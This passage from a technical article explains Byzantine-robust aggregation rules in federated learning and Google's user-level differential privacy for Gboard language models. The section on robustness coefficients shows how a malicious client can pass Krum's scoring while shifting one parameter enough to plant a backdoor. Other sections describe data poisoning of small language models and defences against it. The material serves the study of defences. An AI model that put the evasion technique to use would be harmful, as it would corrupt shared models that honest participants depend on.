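2. It adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of those distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score, unchanged, and ignores all the others.

For every honest client, there are at least $n - f - 1$ other honest clients, so its score never has to include the distance to an attacker. With five clients and $f = 1$, the score covers the two nearest neighbours.

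| Client's value | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9,761.44 + 9,781.21 | 19,542.65 |

Krum therefore also returns 1.1, though the agreement is partly luck. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a variant that counts one more neighbour, which lets it tolerate any $f$ below $n/2$, while the original needs $f$ below $(n-2)/2$. On these five numbers the variant would return 1.0, which scores 0.09, while 1.1 scores 0.11. The theoretical results on Krum below are for this variant.

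Whatever the fifth client sends, it can move the median only between 1.0 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean only between 0.967 and 1.1. Clipping with a limit of 2 left it a range of 0.8. But the operator sets a clipping limit in advance, while the median's range depends on what the other clients send. If they had sent 0, 0, 100 and 100, the fifth client could have put the median anywhere from 0 to 100. Over all possible inputs, the sensitivity of a plain median is still infinite, which is one reason the Tournesol platform uses a regularised median.

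The rules differ more when the model has many parameters. Suppose three clients send $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The coordinate-wise median is $(0, 0, 0)$, so the model doesn't change even though every client sent a nonzero update. Krum would return one client's entire update and discard the other two. An extension called MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores instead. In the running example with $m = 4$, it returns 1.025, the mean of the four honest values.

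Krum and MultiKrum are also slow in large rounds, because they compute the distance between every pair of client updates, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. A round of 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million pairs, and each distance involves every parameter of the model.

### What a robust rule guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave a definition that covers all of these rules. Let $S$ be any group of $n - f$ clients and $\bar{x}_S$ the mean of their updates. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every possible set of updates and every such group,

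$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error of the rule if $S$ is the honest group. On the right, $\kappa$ multiplies the spread of the group, which is the average squared distance of its members from their mean. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and plain averaging has no finite $\kappa$.

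The inequality has to hold for every group because the server has no way to identify the honest clients. In the running example, the four clients that sent ordinary values have a mean of 1.025 and a spread of 0.0219. The output of 1.1 is off by 0.075, so the squared error is about a quarter of the spread. But 100 could have come from an honest client and 0.8 from an attacker. The honest mean would then be 25.825, and the output would be off by 24.725. The definition allows this error because the spread would also be much larger, and the squared error would be almost exactly a third of it.

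A third is also the smallest $\kappa$ any rule can achieve with five clients and $f = 1$, since $\kappa$ is always at least $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose $f$ clients send 1 and the other $n - f$ send 0. The zeros form a group with no spread, so the rule must return 0. Another eligible group, made up of all the ones and $n - 2f$ of the zeros, has mean $f/(n-f)$ and spread $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error for this group by its spread gives $f/(n-2f)$.

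This floor grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$. At $n/2$, half the clients could send 0 and the other half 1. Either half might be the honest one and neither has any spread, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. No rule that only compares updates can avoid this, although a server with its own trusted data can also use that data.

Allouah and colleagues worked out how close the common rules come to the lower bound on $\kappa$. Up to constant factors, and with $r = f/(n-2f)$, their upper bounds on $\kappa$ are $r(1+r)$ for the trimmed mean, $1 + r$ for Krum and $(1+r)^2$ for the coordinate-wise median. When attackers are rare, $r$ is close to zero, so the bound for the trimmed mean is also close to zero, while the bounds for Krum and the median stay near 1.

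### Krum against MultiKrum

Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum to Krum, although most of the theory concerned Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, set out to extend the theory to MultiKrum. They define a rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality holds, then give upper and lower bounds on it.

For 100 clients with $f = 10$, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.20 and 6.56, and MultiKrum's between 0.50 and 2.62 when it averages the 90 best-scoring updates. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. MultiKrum's much lower upper bound fits its better record in experiments, but the ranges overlap between 1.20 and 2.62, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is more robust. When attackers are few, MultiKrum's upper bound is below Krum's only if $m$, the number of updates it averages, exceeds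 roughly 17% of the number of clients.

MultiKrum's upper bound is probably loose. With $f = 0$ and $m = n$, MultiKrum is the mean of all the updates and has no error, but the bound is still 1. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but it is the first only under this definition of robustness. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a guarantee for a close variant under an older definition, which measures the error against the largest distance between two honest updates.

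All these coefficients share a weakness that matters for backdoors. The definition adds up the spread over all parameters, so a rule can satisfy it even when an attacker concentrates all the permitted error in one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest clients' values for each one vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2{,}000{,}000\,\sigma^2$, but the squared distance from the honest mean to each honest update is only about $1{,}000{,}000\,\sigma^2$. An attacker can therefore send the honest mean with a single parameter shifted by almost $1{,}000\,\sigma$ and still score lower than the honest clients, and Krum will return its update. MultiKrum would average that update with 89 others, which reduces the shift to about $11\,\sigma$. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean avoid the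 problem because they treat each parameter separately. The attacker needs a good estimate of the honest mean, but a client that takes part regularly can get one from the models the server sends out.

### The cost to honest minorities

Suppose that five honest hospitals send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, because two of them treat patients the others rarely see. The mean is 0.4, but the median and Krum's choice are both 0, so those two hospitals have no effect on the model.

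A different rule wouldn't necessarily help. If the operator has set $f = 2$, the three zeros form a group of $n - f$ clients with no spread, and any rule with a finite $\kappa$ has to return 0. Protecting against two attackers who agree here means also ignoring two honest clients who agree. With $f = 1$, the clients at 1 can affect the result. The trimmed mean drops one 0 and one 1 and returns 0.33, and MultiKrum with $m = 4$ averages three zeros and a one to get 0.25. An operator that sets $f$ higher than necessary to be safe therefore takes influence away from honest minorities. Bareilles and colleagues use the same kind of split, with just under half the clients at 1 and the rest at 0, to prove their lower bound for Krum.

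Over a whole training run, the disagreement among honest clients turns into an error that more training cannot remove. Let $G^2$ be a limit on the spread of the honest clients' gradients, whatever the model's current parameters. Allouah and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent with an $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule and a suitable learning rate, the resulting model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

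$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible loss, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. If the left side is zero, training has stopped at a point that suits the honest clients as a group. The second term on the right shrinks as training continues, but the first stays constant and is zero only if all honest clients have the same gradient.

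Part of this error is unavoidable. An attacker can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, so every training algorithm's worst-case error is at least proportional to $(f/n)\,G^2$. The trimmed mean roughly matches this bound when $f$ is well below $n/2$, but the median and Krum have no such guarantee.

Disagreement can also reduce the number of attackers that a federation can survive. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use a more realistic assumption, in which the spread of honest gradients may be as large as $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H \rVert^2$. Clients may then disagree more when the model is far from good. Under this assumption no algorithm can guarantee anything unless

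$$\frac{f}{n} \le \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

The limit is a half with $B = 0$, as before, but falls to a third with $B^2 = 1$ and to a tenth with $B^2 = 8$. The minimum error rises well before the limit. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the squared gradient in the worst case is at least $0.031\,G^2$ if $B = 0$, and eight times as much if $B^2 = 7$. These figures come from loss functions built to be as difficult as possible, so a real group of hospitals may do better. But if the hospitals differ a great deal, an honest majority may not be enough to protect them.

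### Momentum and mixing

Researchers have two main ways to make honest updates look more alike before the server applies one of these rules. Momentum deals with random noise. Because clients train on random batches, two with identical data will still send different updates. With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t .$$

If the noise is independent from round to round and $\beta$ is 0.9, the variance of the noise eventually falls to about a nineteenth of its original value. An attacker then has less room to hide among honest updates. But the average settles on the client's own typical gradient, so momentum doesn't reduce the differences between the gradients of a children's hospital and a geriatric one. It also helps little with phones that take part only once, since they have no earlier gradients to average.

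Mixing deals with differences in data as well. In nearest neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues propose, the server replaces every update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, itself included, and then applies a rule such as the median or Krum to the averages. In the running example with $f = 1$, the four nearest updates to any honest client are the four honest ones, so each honest value becomes 1.025. The attacker's nearest four are 100, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 25.825. The median of the five mixed values is 1.025, so mixing has removed the error entirely.

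For the five hospitals that sent 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, mixing with $f = 1$ turns the zeros into 0.25 and the ones into 0.5. The median rises from 0 to 0.25, so the minority regains some influence. With $f = 2$ the median after mixing is still 0, as it has to be.

In general, mixing lowers $\kappa$ for the median and Krum to the order of $f/n$ when $f$ is a fixed fraction below half, which brings the training error within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum. Allouah and colleagues prove this for clients that compute gradients on all their data, and show that the guarantee holds on average for clients that use random batches and momentum. The team also reports clearly better results than earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mixing requires another comparison of every pair of updates.

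An older method, bucketing, first puts clients into random groups and averages the updates within each group. This also reduces the spread on average, but an attacker spoils the average of whichever group it lands in. With groups of two, 20 attackers among 100 clients could spoil 20 of the 50 averages, which doubles their share from 20% to 40%. Allouah and colleagues criticize bucketing for its poor worst-case behavior.

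### False updates and false data

A data-poisoning attacker is weaker than a Byzantine client because it can only fill its dataset with false examples before training and must then follow the protocol. Earlier theory gave the same guarantee on training error for both, but experiments repeatedly found that the arbitrary updates a Byzantine client can send did more damage to performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation.

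They measure uniform stability, which is close to the notion of sensitivity. It is the largest change in the model's loss on any example when one training example of one honest client changes. If a model depends heavily on single examples, it may do well on its training data and badly on new data. For $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$ and gradients no longer than $C$, misbehaving clients add the following amounts to this change, up to constant factors:

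$$\text{poisoned data: } \gamma C^2 T\,\frac{f}{n-f} \qquad\qquad \text{arbitrary updates: } \gamma C^2 T \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

The formula for arbitrary updates is a lower bound on the worst case when at least a third of the clients are Byzantine. With 15 clients, the two fractions are 0.5 and 1 if 5 clients are Byzantine, and 0.875 and 2.65 if 7 are.

The results are for SMEA, which averages the $n - f$ gradients that are most consistent with one another. For a model with a single parameter, this is the set of $n - f$ gradients with the smallest variance. In an example with 15 clients and $f = 5$, five honest clients have a gradient of $+1$, five have $-1$, and no possible dataset gives a gradient outside $[-1, 1]$. The five Byzantine clients send 2. The 2s and the $+1$s are the most consistent ten, with a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the ten honest gradients. SMEA therefore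 discards the honest gradients of $-1$ and returns 1.5, which is larger than any honest client could send.

Next, suppose one training example changes at one honest client, slightly changing its gradient. The Byzantine clients notice and start sending an enormous value. SMEA drops them and averages the ten honest gradients, which nearly cancel. Changing a single honest record can therefore determine whether the model moves by 1.5 units per step or hardly at all.

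Clients that only poison their data can't do either of these things, because their gradients come from the real loss function and so can't exceed 1, and they have to fix their datasets before training starts, so they can't react to what they see. But they can still make the choice between groups of clients nearly tied. Suppose three clients have gradients of 0, $-1$ and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest pair. It picks 0 and 0.99 and returns 0.495. If changing one honest record moves the first gradient to $-0.02$, the closest pair becomes $-0.02$ and $-1$, and the rule returns $-0.51$. The same change would have moved a plain average by less than 0.01, so robust rules that select clients can make a single honest record much more influential than plain averaging does.

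When fewer than a third of clients are Byzantine, the size of the gap is an open question. With 1% of clients misbehaving, the fraction for poisoned data is about 0.01 and the best known upper bound for arbitrary updates is about 0.1, but nobody has proved that an attack can reach that bound. Boudou and colleagues ran simulations with 15 clients and between 1 and 7 attackers, and arbitrary updates caused a larger error than poisoned data in every case. The simulations used the same artificial one-parameter problem as the proofs, so they are weak evidence about neural networks.

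A practical response is to limit the stronger attacker to what the weaker one can do. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a client show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust rule against false data.

### Tests on language models

In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules on small language models. They trained three kinds of model from scratch over 200 rounds, each using 20 of the 200 clients. Malicious clients poisoned their data by replacing every word fragment the model was supposed to predict with a random one, but otherwise followed the protocol. The researchers measured perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table shows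 the results for a GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text spread evenly across the clients.

| Rule | No malicious clients | 10% malicious | 40% malicious | Rise from 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,242.91 | 1,303.02 | 1,590.56 | 27.97% |
| Averaging with norm bounds | 1,809.27 | 1,828.13 | 2,683.53 | 48.32% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1,484.69 | 1,441.44 | 1,751.07 | 17.95% |
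| Trimmed mean | 1,241.55 | 1,326.15 | 1,689.16 | 36.05% |
| MultiKrum | 1,242.08 | 1,275.34 | 1,449.72 | 16.72% |
| FedLNS | 1,246.57 | 1,247.28 | 1,281.63 | 2.82% |

The median's perplexity rises by a smaller percentage than that of plain averaging, but it starts so much higher that it is still worse when 40% of the clients are malicious. The trimmed mean and the norm bounds also end up worse than plain averaging. The norm bounds do badly even without an attack, probably because the limit was low enough to slow honest training. MultiKrum does better than plain averaging at every level of attack, but the researchers gave it and the trimmed mean the true share of malicious clients, which a real operator wouldn't know.

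FedLNS uses only the parameters of the normalisation layers, a small part of the model that rescales signals between its other layers, to decide which clients to reject. The server stores each client's latest change to these parameters and measures how far each current client's change is from the median of the stored changes. If the clients fall into two clusters, the server rejects the cluster further from the median and averages the full updates from the remaining clients.

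This works well against clients that train on random words. But a client that passes the check gets its full weight, with no limit on the rest of its update. Li and colleagues also assume that attackers don't imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers or create fake identities, and that the server can recognise a returning client. Those assumptions suit a group of companies better than a population of anonymous phones.

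The table is limited evidence because a perplexity near 1,250 means the model has learned very little. A usable language model typically has a perplexity in the tens or lower on ordinary English. This early in training, a rule that slows learning may do more harm than the attackers. The LLaMA-style model, trained on Stack Overflow posts, reached a perplexity of 213 without an attack, and the rules ranked differently on it. With 40% malicious clients, its perplexity was 286.73 with plain averaging, 254.94 with the median, 254.52 with the trimmed mean, 228.52 with MultiKrum and 217.14 with FedLNS. Better training may not be the reason, since the texts and vocabularies also differ, but the median's poor result on Wikipedia text clearly doesn't hold for every model.

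Some of the same researchers later tested another defence on pretrained models. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), clients fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 to classify news articles and questions, and attackers had to keep their updates close to the current shared model. The new defence improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing ones and lowered perplexity by 13.34%. The attack and the task are too different for a direct comparison with FedLNS, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that the choice of defence may matter less when clients fine-tune a model that already works.

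## Google's keyboard models and user-level differential privacy

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, uses small language models to predict the next word and to rank the words a user may have meant. Google trains these models on what people type, using rounds of federated learning that each involve thousands of phones. In the published method, the server adds up clipped updates and then adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals almost nothing specific to any one person. The server doesn't compare updates with one another, as a median or Krum would. The clipping limit is therefore meant to protect privacy, and it constrains phones that follow the protocol more reliably than phones that cheat.

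### The guarantee in ε and in ρ

Let $M$ be the training procedure, including its random noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of training data that are identical except that one of them lacks everything from a single user. The procedure satisfies user-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta ,$$

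and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. $E$ might be all the models that complete "my door code is" with one particular number. The allowance for failure, $\delta$, is $10^{-10}$ in Google's reports.

Google also reports a number called $\rho$, which belongs to a variant named zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. Take any model that training might produce, and let $L$ be the natural logarithm of how much more likely that model is with the user's data than without. $L$ varies with the random noise. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, averaged over the models that training with the user's data might produce,

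$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big] \le e^{t(t+1)\rho} \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

and again the same must hold with the two collections swapped. If $L$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$, the two sides are equal, so the condition says roughly that $L$ is never more spread out than that.

Privacy loss is easy to calculate in this unit. If one user can change a sum by a length of at most $\Delta$, and the server adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter, then $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. When the server publishes several such sums, their values of $\rho$ add up.

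In February 2022 Google deployed a Spanish next-word model with $\rho = 0.81$, its first production language model with a formal guarantee. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, equate this with $\varepsilon = 8.9$. The value of $\rho$ gives a better idea of the typical case than $\varepsilon$, which makes the guarantee sound almost worthless because $e^{8.9}$ is about 7,300. At this $\rho$, $L$ has a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of about 1.27, so a typical model is perhaps two or three times as likely with the user's data as without. $L$ exceeds 8.9 only about once in ten billion training runs, and $\varepsilon$ is large because $\delta$ is so small. Xu and Zhang follow a convention that considers an $\varepsilon$ of 10 reasonable for machine learning and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 strong.

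### One training run

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than twenty models with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2. The next-word model for British English is a typical case:

1. Google first trains the model on public web pages. This saves about 1,000 rounds of training on phones.
2. In each round at least 6,500 phones download the current model. Besides meeting the usual conditions, such as being plugged in, a phone must have waited 72 hours since it last took part. A timer on the phone keeps track.
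3. Each phone trains the model on its own text and clips its update to a length of 5.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds noise and divides by 6,500. The noise has a standard deviation of 35 for each parameter, which is the clipping limit times a noise multiplier of 7.
5. The server applies the result to the model. Training ends after 980 rounds.

An absent phone counts as sending an update of zeros, so one phone can change the sum by a length of at most 5 and the average by at most 0.00077. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.0054 in any given direction, seven times the phone's maximum effect. An observer who compares the result with what it would have been without the phone can't distinguish the phone's effect from ordinary noise.

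In the first round, the noise is larger than the average update it is added to. A Gboard model with a 10,000-word vocabulary has 2.4 million parameters, and the noise across all of them has a length of about 8.3. The average update can't be longer than 5, because each user's update is clipped to at most 5. The model still learns because the noise points in a random direction each round, while honest users' updates consistently point toward better predictions.

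Larger rounds allow stronger privacy with little or no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both settings put the same amount of noise into the average, and on more than three language tasks the larger rounds gave similar or slightly better accuracy. Because $\rho$ falls with the square of the multiplier, the larger setting has a $\rho$ about 168 times smaller if phones take part equally often in both settings. A group of five hospitals can't get this benefit because it has no more participants to add.

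### Why Google chose DP-FTRL

The standard algorithm for this kind of training, DP-FedAvg, clips the updates and adds fresh noise in every round. Its strong guarantees rely on random sampling. If the server picked 6,500 of Britain's roughly 2.4 million Gboard phones at random, each phone would have a 0.27% chance of taking part in a round. Someone who saw the result wouldn't know whether a given phone had taken part, and this uncertainty would strengthen the privacy guarantee. Google can't sample this way because phones become available when their owners plug them in. It trained a Spanish model with DP-FedAvg in 2020 and tested it for memorised text, but Xu and colleagues note that this work had no formal guarantee.

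DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) doesn't need random sampling. The server adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and builds the running total of all updates from as few blocks as possible. After 980 rounds, for example, the total consists of blocks of 512, 256, 128, 64, 16 and 4 rounds, so it contains six portions of noise instead of the 980 that DP-FedAvg would have added.

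The drawback is that each update enters several blocks, and every block reveals a little about it. For the British model, one phone could take part at most four times, with at least 226 rounds between one time and the next. The worst case works out as follows:

- In the blocks of 1 to 128 rounds, the four updates always fall into different blocks. There are eight block sizes and four updates, which makes 32 units of $\rho$, where one unit is $1/(2 \cdot 7^2)$.
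- One block of 256 rounds can contain two of the phone's updates. The phone can then change that sum by twice the clipping limit, which costs four units. The other two updates cost one unit each.
- The finished block of 512 rounds can contain three of the updates, which costs nine units.

The total is 47 units, or $47/98 = 0.48$, which is the $\rho$ that Xu and colleagues report for the model. Without random sampling, adding fresh noise in each round would require a multiplier of about 2.04 to give the same guarantee. After 980 rounds, the noise in the running total would have a standard deviation of about 64 times the clipping limit, compared with 17 times under DP-FTRL.

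### Limiting how often a phone takes part

A longer timer also lowers $\rho$ by spacing a phone's appearances further apart. The 2022 Spanish model used a 24-hour timer, which kept a phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart. For its successor, Google raised the timer to 144 hours. The minimum gap grew to 526 rounds, $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35, and predictions improved slightly.

The number of available phones limits the gap between a phone's turns. Spain had an estimated 4.21 million phones available for training, so with 6,500 in each round, every phone would have had its turn after about 647 rounds. With a million phones, the maximum gap is about 153 rounds, and some phones would have to take part around twenty times in 3,000 rounds. The table shows several next-word models from the 2023 report.

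| Model | Estimated phones (millions) | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| English, UK | 2.38 | 980 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |

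Users in Portugal got the weakest guarantee because there are fewer of them. The guarantee also depends on the timer, which was only 48 hours for the first US model, although that model had 13 million phones.

Training with differential privacy did little harm to the quality of suggestions. In live tests, users picked the US model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the neural network it replaced, which Google had trained without differential privacy. In Brazil, they picked them 0.18% more often. Five European models did considerably better than their predecessors, but the predecessors were simpler models that relied on counts of word sequences, so this comparison is little help in judging how much differential privacy reduces quality.

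The guarantee applies to each device, so it is weaker for a person who types on two phones. It doesn't count the privacy loss from trial runs that Google used to choose settings, and it depends on Google's server adding the noise correctly. It does cover every intermediate model, which matters because thousands of phones receive one in each round.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

By February 2024, Google had more than thirty Gboard models with guarantees between $\varepsilon = 0.994$ and $\varepsilon = 13.69$. The models for Brazil and for Spanish speakers in Latin America had the lowest value. Xu and Zhang explain that more than 12,000 phones took part in each round of training the Brazilian model, and that no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. At $\varepsilon = 0.994$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, down from 7,300 for the first Spanish model.

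Part of this improvement came from matrix factorization, a better way of correlating the noise across rounds that replaces the fixed blocks with a pattern designers can optimise. For the model in Spain, that change alone lowered $\varepsilon$ from 5.37 to 3.42. Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, study the same technique on a simpler problem, a running mean. If there are $n$ rounds and a user must wait $b$ rounds between contributions, the user can contribute at most $k = \lceil n/b \rceil$ times. For the noise patterns in practical use, they prove that the error of the final mean is at least proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Improving these patterns therefore cannot reduce the error below a limit that rises with the number of times a user can contribute.

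Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has a differential privacy guarantee, since Google has replaced all the older ones. They also report that pretraining on artificial conversations, written by a large language model without access to user data, raised next-word accuracy by a relative 22.8% over pretraining on ordinary web text, before any training on phones. After training on real typing, the models pretrained on artificial text were only slightly more accurate, though they had trained faster.

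The newest results come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), which describes training with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Outsiders can verify what software is running in them. In a live test on some of Gboard's users, an English model trained this way had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after an adjustment for the noise method. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of the production model's two months.

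### Choosing the clipping limit

The noise is proportional to the clipping limit, so a limit of 10 would require twice as much noise as a limit of 5. A lower limit requires less noise but shortens more of the honest updates, especially unusual ones.

Quantile-based adaptive clipping estimates the limit that a chosen share of updates, here half, fall within. Each phone reports a single bit, which is 1 if its update is no longer than the current estimate. The server adds noise to the count of 1s and compares the resulting share with the target. In Xu and colleagues' version, if 80% of updates are within the estimate, the next estimate is about 6% lower. A dishonest phone has little effect if it can send only one bit, because a false bit changes the share by 1/6,500, however long the phone's update is.

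Adaptive clipping is hard to combine with DP-FTRL, which needs the same limit throughout a block of rounds. The server therefore adopts a new estimate of the limit only at certain restarts, the first after 128 rounds and the rest 1,024 rounds apart. A fixed limit gave equal or slightly better accuracy and was more reliable. With adaptive clipping, the German model learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds. Google now uses adaptive clipping in small trial runs of 500 phones per round to find a suitable limit, then fixes that limit for the full run. The British model's limit of 5 was estimated this way, and similar values suited the other languages.

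In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that trial runs also use private data. They tested clipping methods on a language model with about a billion parameters, which 1,000 simulated clients fine-tuned to classify text. To account for tuning, they gave competing methods only a third of the privacy budget. Their method needs no tuning of the privacy settings. In the first round, the clients vote privately on a starting clipping limit, and the server then lowers it in proportion to the model's error on a validation set.

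On a task with two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 2$, DP-LAC reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a fixed limit and 54.9% for quantile clipping. Differences in budget don't fully explain the gap, because when every method had the full budget and default settings, a simplified DP-LAC scored 70.5% and the other two about 56%. But the server used the task's own validation data, and a real operator is unlikely to have data that convenient. On a second task at $\varepsilon = 8$, DP-LAC's advantage over a fixed limit was only 0.2 percentage points. The poor results for quantile clipping agree with Google's experience that a fixed limit works at least as well.

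### How many examples one user may supply

Gboard's server receives one clipped update per phone and weights all phones equally, so a person who types all day has the same maximum effect as someone who writes one message. Gboard therefore doesn't need a separate cap on the number of sentences a phone trains on. By contrast, an operator that collects individual records has to limit each user's contribution before it computes anything, a step researchers call contribution bounding.

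Suppose an operator wants to know how often people accept a suggested word. Nine users supply ten records each and a tenth supplies 110. Each record is 1 if the user accepted the suggestion and 0 if they rejected it. The tenth user could change the total by 110 and the average over all 200 records by 0.55. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and Laplace noise, the usual choice for a guarantee without $\delta$, the average size of the noise would be 0.55. The result would be useless because the true average lies between 0 and 1.

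*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) derives the way to limit such a user that gives the smallest worst-case error. The operator keeps all the records but moves a heavy user's values toward the middle of the range. The next table applies the paper's formula to the ten users.

| Most that one user can change the total | Largest possible bias | Average noise | Sum of the two |
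|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (no limit) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The best limit is 10. The nine light users' records stay as they are, while the heavy user's zeros count as 0.455 and their ones as 0.545, so their 110 records can together change the total by at most 10. If this user accepted every suggestion and the others accepted none, the true rate would be 55%, but the operator would get 30% before adding noise, and the model would be biased against the heavy user.

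For a single number, Rameshwar and Tandon's general rule sets the limit at the $\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil$-th largest contribution, which here is the second largest. With $\varepsilon = 4$ the limit is the largest contribution, so the operator would not reduce the heavy user's contribution, and the noise would be about 0.14. The rule is designed for the worst possible records. If the heavy user accepts about half of all suggestions, squeezing the values toward 0.5 causes almost no bias, and a tighter limit would be better. Even so, in their simulations with randomly drawn records, the method had much lower average error than a widely used earlier one.

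### Messages that involve several people

A message can reveal something about its recipient as well as its sender. If Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering from surgery, a guarantee for the sender's data protects Alice, although the message is about Bob's health. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for everyone whom an example involves. Under this guarantee, two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only in the contents of examples that involve one particular person, whoever wrote them. Who wrote to whom is the same in both datasets, so the guarantee does not protect that information.

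The operator must then choose a subset of examples in which no person appears more than $k$ times. One person's limit can exclude other people's data. For example, if Bob appears in four of five emails among four people and the limit is two per person, the operator must drop at least two of Bob's emails, even if everyone else in them is well below the limit. Finding the largest permitted subset is computationally hard in general, so Ganesh and colleagues use a simple procedure that goes through the examples, starting with those that involve the fewest people, and keeps each one that doesn't put anyone over the limit.

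In a test on 1.7 million abstracts of research papers, each belonging to all of the paper's authors, a simple selection procedure kept 475,831 abstracts under a limit of three papers per author. The best possible selection had 482,128, so the procedure was nearly optimal, but the limit itself removed 72% of the data.

The procedure also favours papers with few authors, which were worse training material. A small language model trained on a random subset of the same size, with the same noise, did clearly better. The procedure's bias hurt the model about as much as reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 1.4 or more. However, deliberately including more papers with many authors left room for fewer papers overall, which meant more noise, and for the language model this cancelled the benefit. Repeating examples from authors who were below their limit helped at every privacy level tested, again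 because a larger dataset needs less noise. On an artificial classification problem, a compromise between size and balance improved accuracy, so the best choice depends on the task.

Gboard's privacy guarantee treats each message as the data of the phone that trains on it, even if the message is about someone else. If ten friends type Bob's secret on their phones, the secret gets only the weaker protection that applies to a group of ten.

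### Who enforces the limit

In Google's published algorithms, the phone clips its own update. The reported guarantee covers "well-behaved" clients, which follow the algorithm and respect the participation limits. A phone that breaks these rules doesn't weaken anyone else's privacy, because the noise still hides every update of length 5 or less. But the guarantee doesn't limit that phone's effect on the model.

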